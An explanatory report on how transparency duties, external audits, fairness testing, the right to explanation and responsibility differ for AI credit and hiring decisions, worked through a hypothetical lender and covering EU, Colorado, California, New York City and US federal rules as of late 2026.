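# Transparency, audits and the right to explanation in AI: how the requirements interact

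## What transparency, audits, explanation and responsibility each require

Many organisations now use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Banks score loan applicants, employers filter job applications, and public agencies check benefit claims. The people affected often don't know that software was involved, and those who do usually can't see how it reached its result.

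Governments and researchers have responded with several requirements. An organisation may have to disclose that it uses an AI system and how the system works in general. It may also have to let an outsider audit the system, test whether its results differ between groups of people, explain a single decision to the person it affects, and answer for errors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that people often confuse these ideas. The requirements overlap, but each involves giving different information to different people, so an organisation can fully meet one and still fail another.

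### A lender and a refused applicant

Credit scoring shows the differences well because the numbers are simple. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, defines a credit score in *What is a credit score?* as a prediction of how a person will handle credit, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. A scoring model is the formula that produces the score from the past payments, current debts, account ages and recent credit applications in a person's credit file.

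The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in a US bank supervisor's manual for its examiners, describes the traditional way to build a credit-scoring model. The modeller takes a large sample of past accounts, sorts them into good and bad by how the borrowers paid, and looks for characteristics that separate the two groups. Each answer on a characteristic earns points, which add up to the score. Newer machine-learning models can combine the same information in ways that a points table would not capture, but they still output a number.

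The lender turns the score into a decision by choosing a cut-off. It refuses applicants who score below the cut-off and accepts the rest. A higher cut-off means fewer bad loans but also fewer customers. Choosing it is a business decision for the lender, even when the lender bought the model from someone else.

Suppose a lender buys its model from another company. That company is the developer, the lender is the deployer, and each loan applicant is an affected person. The lender sets its cut-off score at 640 and decides 10,000 applications in a year. It approves 3,000 of the 6,000 applicants from group A, or 50%, and 1,520 of the 4,000 from group B, or 38%. The groups could be men and women, or younger and older applicants. One of the 5,480 applicants it refuses has a score of 612 because their file wrongly records a missed payment.

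This lender may have two separate problems. It denied one applicant a loan because of a false record, and its approval rate for group B is 12 percentage points below its rate for group A. Someone should investigate the gap, though it doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups might differ in debts or payment histories.

### The five requirements

A **transparency duty** requires disclosing to the public, customers or authorities that an AI system is in use, what it is for and how it works in general. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* distinguishes disclosing that a model exists from disclosing how it works, and an organisation can easily do one without the other. The lender could tell every applicant that software scores them without saying what the software takes into account. A fuller notice might add that the model uses payment history and current debts, and that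 the lender applies a cut-off. Either way, all 10,000 applicants get the same notice.

In an **external audit**, someone independent of the organisation that built or uses a system examines it against stated criteria. An auditor might check a scoring model for accuracy, security, compliance with a particular law or differences between groups. A good result on one of these is no evidence about the rest, so knowing that a system was audited is of little use without knowing what the auditor checked.

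Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" only for auditors whom the organisation hires, and call regulators, journalists and non-profits "third-party" auditors. Verma and colleagues use "external" for all of them, which is the sense here. The auditor also needs access to the system. Cen and Alur argue that this should be at least black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs but not inspect the model, its data or its documents. They concede that black-box access alone doesn't let an auditor judge what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

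**Fairness testing** measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. The most obvious test compares approval rates, here 50% and 38%. Analysts often report this as an impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the group approved most often. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes two other comparisons for lending: approval rates among people who actually repay, and repayment rates among the applicants a lender accepts. Fairness testing is often part of an audit, but the lender can run the test itself, and many audits don't cover fairness.

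The **right to explanation** is a person's legal right to learn how an organisation reached a decision about them. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governs its system, from outcome-based ones, which cover what happened in a particular case. The refused applicant needs an outcome-based explanation that gives the reasons for the refusal and the data about them that went into the score. The data matter because the applicant knows there was no missed payment, but the lender doesn't.

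The lender can only pass on what it knows, though. The FDIC notes that vendors of scoring models are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas or program code. A vendor may regard these as trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the law protects because the holder keeps it confidential. The lender may then be able to show the applicant the file and the score but not explain how the file led to the score.

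**Assignment of responsibility.** Assigning responsibility means deciding who has to fix the problem when something goes wrong and who, if anyone, has to pay. In the lender's case, the candidates include whoever reported the payment as missed, the company that keeps the credit file, the developer and the lender. According to *Transparency and Accountability*, a firm that builds bought components into its own product is typically responsible for the whole product, as a carmaker is for defective tyres. Similarly, the FDIC allows a bank to have outside experts check that a scoring model works, but the bank's management remains responsible for ensuring that the checks are adequate.

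*Accountability Capture* (2025) adopts Mark Bovens's model, in which accountability involves an actor, a forum to which the actor owes an account, and a relationship between them. The forum might be a regulator, a court or a complaints body. In *FunnelAudit*'s (2026) version, the forum must be able to question the actor and judge the answer. If the lender names a responsible manager but nobody can make that manager reply to the applicant, the applicant gains very little.

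### How they compare

Asking who owes an account, and to whom, is a quick way to tell the five requirements apart. It also helps to ask what the account is about, when it is due and what evidence it takes. The answers vary between legal systems, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Requirement | Who owes the duty | Who receives the result | System or single decision | When it falls due | What evidence it needs |
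|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Developer and deployer | The public, customers or authorities | System | Before or at first use, and after major changes | A description of the system's purpose, inputs, general working and limits |
| External audit | Developer or deployer, which must let the auditor in | The organisation, an authority, sometimes the public | System | Before use, at intervals, or after an incident | Stated criteria, and access to the system and often to its data and documents |
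| Fairness testing | Developer before sale; deployer on its own decisions | Managers, auditors or authorities | System | Before use and regularly during it | Many decisions, with the group each person belongs to |
| Right to explanation | Deployer, often with the developer's help | The affected person | Single decision | After the decision, often on request | That person's data, the score, the cut-off and the main reasons |
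| Assignment of responsibility | Developer and deployer, each for its own part | The affected person, a regulator or a court | Both | Roles before use; answers after an error | Records of who supplied, changed, checked and approved what |

Fairness testing and explanation need different data, which causes practical problems. Fairness testing takes a little information about thousands of people, including which group each belongs to. An explanation takes a lot of information about one person, which may not include their group. A lender that keeps only yearly totals for each group can compare groups but can't explain a refusal. If it keeps every file in full but has never recorded who belongs to which group, it can explain a refusal but can't compare groups.

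### Why none of them replaces another

Suppose the refused applicant asks for an explanation, and the lender replies that the score of 612 fell short of 640 and that a missed payment did the most to lower it. The applicant can now see the mistake and dispute it. Without such a reply, the applicant might never discover it. Edwards and Veale observe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that a refused loan applicant can't easily tell whether someone entered their data wrongly.

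The same reply contains nothing about the other 9,999 applications, so however well it is worded, the applicant can't learn from it that the lender approves group B less often. That gap is a difference between two averages, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that nobody can estimate such a gap from a single query to a model. Applicants could in principle pool their letters, but Edwards and Veale doubt that this would work, because people would need far better legal and technical means of acting together than they have.

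If the lender's analysts compare the groups instead, they find the gap immediately, but they have no reason to notice the false entry, because it looks exactly like a true one. The error also barely affects their figures. If the applicant belongs to group B and the lender corrects the file, approvals in that group rise from 1,520 to 1,521 and the approval rate rises from 38% to 38.03%.

Closing the gap completely might not help the applicant. The lender could raise group B's approval rate to 50% by approving 2,000 of its 4,000 applicants and still refuse the person with the false entry. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that models with good results on group measures can still produce unfair decisions for some individuals. Equal rates can also hide a problem at group level. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026)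 describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the approval rate while individuals are still treated differently.

A public notice would reveal neither problem. Readers would learn only that a model scores applications and that payment history counts. The notice is still useful because applicants who don't know about the model won't think to ask about it. But Aula and Erkkilä (2024) warn in *AI and transparency* that selective disclosure can make people feel safer than they should, and this lender's notice could easily have that effect even though it is accurate.

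What an audit finds depends on its criteria. An auditor who checks for differences between groups will find the gap. An auditor with black-box access who checks whether the model behaves sensibly will see that a missed payment lowers the score, as it should. The model worked as designed, and the fault was in the applicant's file. Even an auditor looking for false entries who checked 100 of the year's 10,000 files at random would have only a 1% chance of picking this one. Assigning responsibility doesn't uncover anything by itself either, but it gives the applicant somebody to complain to once they know something is wrong.

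Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering why people want to regulate these decisions. Some want to protect individual dignity, some want to know whether the reasoning is legitimate, and some want to prevent errors and bias. Kaminski argues that no one approach can address all of these concerns, and proposes combining individual rights with oversight of whole systems. In Kaminski's account, the two will sometimes support each other and sometimes be in tension.

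### How one requirement affects another

**One duty can supply evidence for another.** The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access support independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as legal liability. Suppose the lender states publicly that its model does not use postcodes. This gives an auditor a specific claim to check, by submitting pairs of test applications that differ only in the postcode and seeing whether the scores change.

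**One duty can obstruct another.** In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations, which should help identify who is responsible for a bad decision, can make this harder because they may give the false impression that the affected person had control over the result. For example, "You missed a payment" sounds like a remark about the applicant's own conduct. An applicant who doesn't remember every bill may believe it, and then nobody asks who put the entry in the file or why the developer gave it so much weight.

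**People can accept one duty in place of another.** If the lender sends an accurate explanation to everyone it refuses, and a journalist then asks why group B does worse, the lender might point to its 5,480 letters as proof that it treats people fairly. To answer the journalist, it would have to compare the two groups' approval rates and explain the difference. Edwards and Veale call this kind of mistake the "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy where little has changed. Audits invite the same mistake, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that powerful interests use to create an impression of accountability without the substance.

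## Working out which duties apply

The law determines which of these requirements the lender must meet, and it varies by place and date. None of the EU, Colorado, California and New York City imposes all five on a lender. Lawmakers have also changed the rules at short notice. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and in July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for credit and hiring by sixteen months.

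### Four facts to establish first

An organisation can work out its duties by establishing what it is deciding, whether it is the developer or the deployer, and where and when the decision takes effect.

The decision comes first because most of these laws cover only certain uses. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion. The lender can therefore ignore that law when scoring loan applicants, but not when using software to screen candidates for a job in the city.

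Colorado's law applies only if the system's output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome. A score that the lender compares with a cut-off of 640 clearly meets that test, but the law doesn't cover a tool that only summarises applications for a loan officer, without scoring or ranking anyone.

One company can be both developer and deployer. A lender that built its own scoring model would be both under EU law, but Colorado would treat it only as a deployer, because its definition of a developer excludes companies that build a system for internal use. If the lender instead bought a general prediction tool and adapted it to score credit, EU law would still give the lender the developer's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, would then require the original supplier to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing.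 A supplier is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A lender may have duties in places other than where it has its head office. Colorado's law protects people who seek a loan, job or home in Colorado from a company that does business there. Appleton (2026), in *The Deadline Moved. Six Things Did Not*, notes that the AI Act applies to deployers established in the EU, and to deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Companies that operate in several US states are likely to face other state laws. For example, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a part.

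The date alone can determine whether a duty applies. Colorado's law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it covers a refusal on 15 January 2027 but not the same refusal on 15 December 2026. In the EU, the date the model first went on the market can matter as much as the date of the decision.

With these facts the organisation can list its duties, which must include those under older laws that don't mention AI. US federal law already requires lenders to notify applicants when they refuse them credit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people rights over fully automated decisions. Colorado's law states that complying with it is no defence under any other law.

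### What each jurisdiction requires

This table compares the main AI-specific duties for credit and hiring. It includes the GDPR where that law fills a gap in the AI Act.

| | EU | Colorado | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers credit? | Yes | Yes | In principle, but most lenders' data is exempt | No |
| Covers hiring? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public disclosure | Developer registers the system; deployer tells the people it affects | Notice before use, which can be a public posting | Notice before use | Summary of the audit results, and notice to candidates |
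| Fairness testing | Developer checks its data for bias | Not required | Not required as such, though a risk assessment is | Yes, as part of the audit |
| External audit | No | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Explanation | Yes, on request | Yes, within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Yes, on request | No |
| Human review | Yes, for fully automated decisions, under the GDPR | Yes, on request, where commercially reasonable | Right to opt out or, in many cases, to appeal to a person instead | No |
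| Start date | 2 December 2027 for most duties; the GDPR already applies | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Enforced since July 2023 |

The differences affect who gets help. Imagine an employer that, like the lender, rejected one candidate because of a false record and accepts people from group B less often than people from group A. If the groups were men and women, New York City's law would expose the gap by requiring an outside auditor to measure it. The rejected candidate would get no reasons. In Colorado, the candidate could find the false record and have it corrected, but nobody would have to measure the gap.

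Kaminski's distinction between individual rights and oversight of whole systems describes this contrast well. Colorado chose individual rights, New York City chose oversight, and the EU chose some of both. But the EU relies on developers to inspect their own work and has delayed most of the duties.

### The EU's new dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses. The law firm briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by Paul, Weiss, gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples. AI can also be high-risk when it is in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices.

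Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers will have to follow the developer's instructions, put someone in charge of oversight and tell people that they are subject to the system. A lender that uses credit scoring will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system.

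These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its preamble, this was mainly because the technical standards that would show developers how to comply were late, and so was the setting up of the national authorities that would supervise them. The European Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards were available, and no later than the new dates. According to Paul, Weiss, the final text dropped that mechanism, so the duties will start on the fixed dates even if the standards are still missing.

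Some disclosure duties kept their original date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 developers of chatbots and similar systems have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, whatever the system's risk level. If a lender takes loan applications through a chatbot, applicants will learn that the chatbot is AI, but the duty doesn't cover a scoring model that runs in the background, because that model doesn't interact with anyone. For now, an applicant's right to know about the scoring model comes from the GDPR and applies only if the decision is fully automated.

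The delay can also last much longer than sixteen months. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date for a system is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If the lender's developer sold its first copy in 2026, it could sell the same model to another lender in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it had not changed the design. This gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid redesigns. Credit models lose accuracy as borrowers' behaviour changes, so the exemption should matter less over time as developers update them, but a developer would have to judge whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*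 gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

### Why most high-risk systems need no outside auditor

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. For credit and hiring systems, the Act does not require an independent party to carry out this assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the developer follows a procedure called internal control for points 2 to 8 of the eight in Annex III. These points include employment and credit scoring. The developer examines its own documentation and quality-management system and declares that the AI system complies. No notified body, meaning an outside organisation with official authority to assess conformity, takes part.

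Only point 1, which covers biometric systems such as remote face recognition, can require an outside assessment. A developer of one of these systems may choose internal control instead if it has fully applied the official standards. If the standards don't exist, or the developer has applied only some of them, it has to use a notified body.

The July 2026 regulation rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products but left the paragraph on points 2 to 8 unchanged. Its preamble confirms that, within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside bodies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

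So when the developer tells the lender that its model has "passed" its EU conformity assessment, the lender should understand that the developer did the assessment itself. The assessment may still have some value, because the developer has to keep documents that an authority can later inspect. But it isn't an external audit, and the lender shouldn't describe it as one to applicants or journalists.

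### Does the EU right to explanation apply yet?

The AI Act contains its own right to explanation, but it is unclear when that right starts to apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

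The wording of the postponement creates a problem for Article 86, the right to explanation. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date and postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not move. However, it only covers decisions that use high-risk systems. Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027.

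One reading is that people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026. Annex III is a public list, and credit scoring is on it. The lawmakers set special dates for several other provisions but not for Article 86. They also allowed "providers of high-risk AI systems" to use sensitive data to look for bias while preparing for the postponed duties. This seems to imply that a system can be high-risk before Article 6 applies.

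The other reading is that nobody can use the right until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. The Commission took this view in a presentation to member states on 15 December 2025, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It wrote that duties such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect", since there is nobody for them to bind. The Commission was commenting on its own proposal, seven months before the final regulation, and its opinion doesn't bind the courts. Appleton, a law professor writing in late July 2026, still called the question arguable.

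The Commission's reading is probably right. Article 43 was also left out of the postponement, because it is in Section 5 of Chapter III. Yet it requires developers to check their systems against requirements that don't apply until December 2027, so giving it practical effect before then would be pointless. Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. If Article 86 applied without Article 6, people would have a broader right to explanation before the high-risk rules started than afterwards.

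The refused applicant may not need Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR already entitles people to information about the logic behind fully automated decisions, so if the lender's software refuses everyone with a score below 640, the applicant can rely on the GDPR now. Article 86 matters more if a loan officer makes the final decision and treats the score as one input among several, because the GDPR right may not cover that.

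Article 111 exempts "operators" of older systems, a term that includes deployers, from the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. On that wording, a lender that keeps using an unchanged model from before December 2027 might never owe this applicant an explanation under Article 86.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad US state law on AI decisions. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, and deployers to complete impact assessments. The legislature first delayed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page, senators introduced the bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on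 14 May.

The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and with them the duty to look for discrimination in advance. Developers must instead give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and instructions for using it and reviewing its output. Deployers must give notice before they use the system. Both must keep records for at least three years. Discrimination remains unlawful under other state laws, and a court that finds it will divide the fault between developer and deployer.

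After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the system played in it
- instructions for requesting more information, such as the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and request human review, and how to use them

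Adverse outcomes include a refusal and an offer on terms so much worse than similar people get that it could effectively deny the applicant the loan.

This list doesn't include the reasons for the decision. A landlord could apparently tell a rejected tenant that software scored the application and that the score counted heavily, without explaining why the score was low. The repealed act would have required the landlord to give the principal reasons. The attorney general has to write detailed rules on these disclosures, and those rules may require more explanation.

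Our applicant is in a better position because federal credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A lender can use its federal notice to satisfy Colorado's law, but only if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. This probably means adding a short statement that an automated system influenced the decision and telling the applicant how to find out more.

Once the applicant knows about the missed payment, they can ask for their data and have the false entry corrected. The law doesn't require the lender to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", so correcting the entry doesn't automatically change the score of 612. The applicant also has to ask for a human review, in which someone with authority to change the decision looks at the evidence again. The lender must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the law doesn't define.

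Trade secrets are exempt from all of these disclosure duties. A deployer that withholds information for this reason must tell the person affected, and a developer that does so must tell the deployer.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the lender ignored the applicant's request, the applicant could complain but could not sue under this law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly do not get the 60 days.

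### The argument over Colorado's rules

The attorney general's department published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026 and held a public hearing on 26 October. Businesses objected mainly to the short preparation period. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised this and possible conflicts with existing laws.

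In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked that the duties in the rules start at least twelve months after the final text appears, or be phased in. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replied that such a policy statement doesn't bind the attorney general and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

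The first point is fair, but the second overlooks the 60 days that the law already gives most companies to correct a mistake. The attorney general also probably couldn't grant a general delay, because the legislature chose 1 January 2027. Crenshaw seems to anticipate this, since the comments include a fallback. If the department cannot extend the deadline, the Chamber wants it to write its enforcement policy into the rules and to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations so that they exclude isolated errors.

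The Chamber's other main objection is about how many systems the law covers. The draft contains a presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision, and Crenshaw wants it narrowed to match the statute. Narrowing it would matter for borderline tools, such as software that flags a few job applications for a closer look. The lender's model would be covered under any plausible version, because a score below 640 means a refusal.

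By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted joint comments calling for stronger rules. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams also testified at the hearing.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, and Crenshaw expected them only shortly before that date. A lender preparing notices in December should treat the October draft as provisional and check for a final version before printing the notices.

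A lawsuit adds some uncertainty. Mills reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, that the case is continuing and that enforcement is suspended. This is a weak reason to ignore the new law, because Colorado has since repealed the act that xAI challenged, and Mills doesn't explain how a suspension would carry over to its replacement. The lender should plan for 1 January, since later commentary assumes that date still stands. In comments, Crenshaw objects that the draft rules retain it, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), writing in *A view from DC* for a privacy professionals' association on 20 November, describes it as the deadline for compliance.

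### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

A business must tell people before it uses automated technology for such a decision, and let them opt out. On request, it must also explain how the technology worked and how the business used its output. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring tools are also exempt from the opt-out, but only if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception would be wise to test for discrimination, even though the rules don't directly require it. Businesses must also complete a risk assessment, with a deadline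 of 31 December 2027 for uses that began before 2026.

Zweifel-Keegan describes the thresholds in California and Colorado as vastly different. California's rules apply only when technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a staff member understands the output, considers it alongside other information and has authority to decide differently. Colorado's law would still apply in that case if the output had a real influence on the result. An employer could therefore avoid California's rules, but not Colorado's, by putting a properly trained person in charge of each decision.

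Zweifel-Keegan also points out that the rules don't reach many systems because the underlying privacy act is limited. The act covers only for-profit businesses that are above certain sizes or make much of their money from selling data. It also exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law. That includes most of what people give a bank when they apply for a personal loan. So although lending is on California's list of significant decisions, our lender would probably owe the refused applicant nothing under these rules. It would still have to follow them when it used software to choose its own staff.

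### The federal position on disparate impact

None of these state rules requires the lender to compare its approval rates for groups A and B. Its main reason to do so in the United States has been the risk of a discrimination claim, which can be for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, so any claim about the gap between 50% and 38% would most likely be for disparate impact.

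The federal government has moved to limit disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directs agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review existing cases, including those about credit. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to amend Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so that the rule would no longer recognise disparate impact. A lender should check which version of Regulation B is in force when it makes its decisions.

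An executive order can't repeal a statute, though. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act. Rejected job applicants and tenants can sue even if no federal agency will support them, and states can enforce their own laws. California's employment regulations, for example, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim.

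The law is least certain for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate-impact claims. The courts, not the CFPB, will ultimately decide that. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Act, so a court or a future administration with a different view could still examine refusals a lender makes today.

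## Testing for unfair outcomes with restricted data

The lender can measure the gap between groups A and B without waiting for the courts. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but finding out which group each applicant belongs to is harder, because the lender may not hold that information and the law may restrict its use.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The lender approves 50% of its 6,000 applicants from group A and 38% of the 4,000 from group B. Dividing 38 by 50 gives an impact ratio of 0.76.

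Analysts often compare this figure with 0.80, a benchmark known as the four-fifths rule. If group A's rate stays at 50%, the lender would have to approve 40% of group B to reach 0.80, which is 1,600 people, or 80 more than it approves now. The lender could also reach 0.80 by refusing another 150 people from group A, which would cut that group's rate to 47.5% without helping anyone. Because either change raises the ratio, readers need both approval rates to interpret an improvement.

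The benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact. An employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and a ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out a claim. The guidelines don't cover lending, but analysts use the same benchmark there. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

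Even in hiring, the benchmark may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of employment law are unconstitutional as interpreted, in the guidelines and elsewhere, by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces them. A lawyer interviewed for SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations, so rejected candidates can still sue. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.

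In credit, the CFPB has finalised the change to Regulation B that it proposed in November 2025. From 21 July 2026, the rule no longer recognises disparate impact, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

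A lender therefore does not break the law just by falling below 0.80. The benchmark is also a crude signal because, as Ferrara points out, a fixed threshold does not adjust for the number of people in each group.

### Why error rates can give a different verdict

The impact ratio treats all refusals alike, whether or not the person would have repaid the loan. An analyst who compares error rates starts with the people who would have repaid and counts how many the lender refused.

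Imagine 100 applicants from each group, with the same approval rates of 50% and 38%. The table shows two possibilities for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, if 45 would repay | Group B, if 60 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Would repay, but refused | 12 of 60 (20%) | 9 of 45 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Would not repay, but approved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total approved | 50 | 38 | 38 |

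The impact ratio is 0.76 whether 45 or 60 people in group B would repay. But if 45 would repay, the lender wrongly refuses one in five good applicants from each group. If 60 would repay, a good applicant from group B is twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one from group A.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. Suppose 45 people in group B would repay, and the lender approves 40 applicants from that group instead of 38 to reach a ratio of 0.80. If both extra borrowers repay, the lender wrongly refuses 7 of the 45, or 16%, down from 20%. The figure for group A is still 20%, so the two groups' rates are no longer equal. The lender has to choose which measure matters more, depending on what it thinks it owes applicants.

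The lender can't fill in this table from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this, perhaps from how those people repaid loans from other lenders. It can calculate approval rates without such an estimate, which helps explain why people use them so often.

### Why the lender may not know who is in which group

Both tests require data on each applicant's group, which lenders often don't have. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept a general ban on asking applicants about characteristics such as race when they apply for credit other than a mortgage. The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also makes accidental discrimination harder for lenders to notice. The same rule created an exception for lenders that collect the data to test themselves.

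In the EU, the rules for testing a lender's decisions for unfair outcomes depend on which groups the lender wants to compare. The GDPR restricts the use of special-category data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion. Age and gender are not on that list (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). A lender can therefore probably compare men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

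EU law long had no specific legal basis for using restricted data to find bias. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the first draft of the AI Act would create one, but only for developers of high-risk systems. The final Act kept that limit in Article 10(5). *It's complicated* (2025) describes the provision as an often overlooked case where the Act gives developers a right, not just a burden.

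The amending regulation of July 2026 replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers, and developers of systems that aren't high-risk. The European Union explained in the preamble that a deployer's own actions can also cause bias. The lender, for example, chose the cut-off of 640, and a developer that tests only the scores would not discover how that cut-off affects group B.

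Article 4a permits deployers to test but doesn't require it. A lender doesn't breach this article by choosing not to check its approval rate for an ethnic group, even if it does so to avoid knowing the result.

### The conditions in Article 4a

An organisation may use special-category data only as far as strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. It also has to meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's usual requirements:

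- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access, and binds those people to confidentiality.
- It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties, or let them access it in any other way.
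- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

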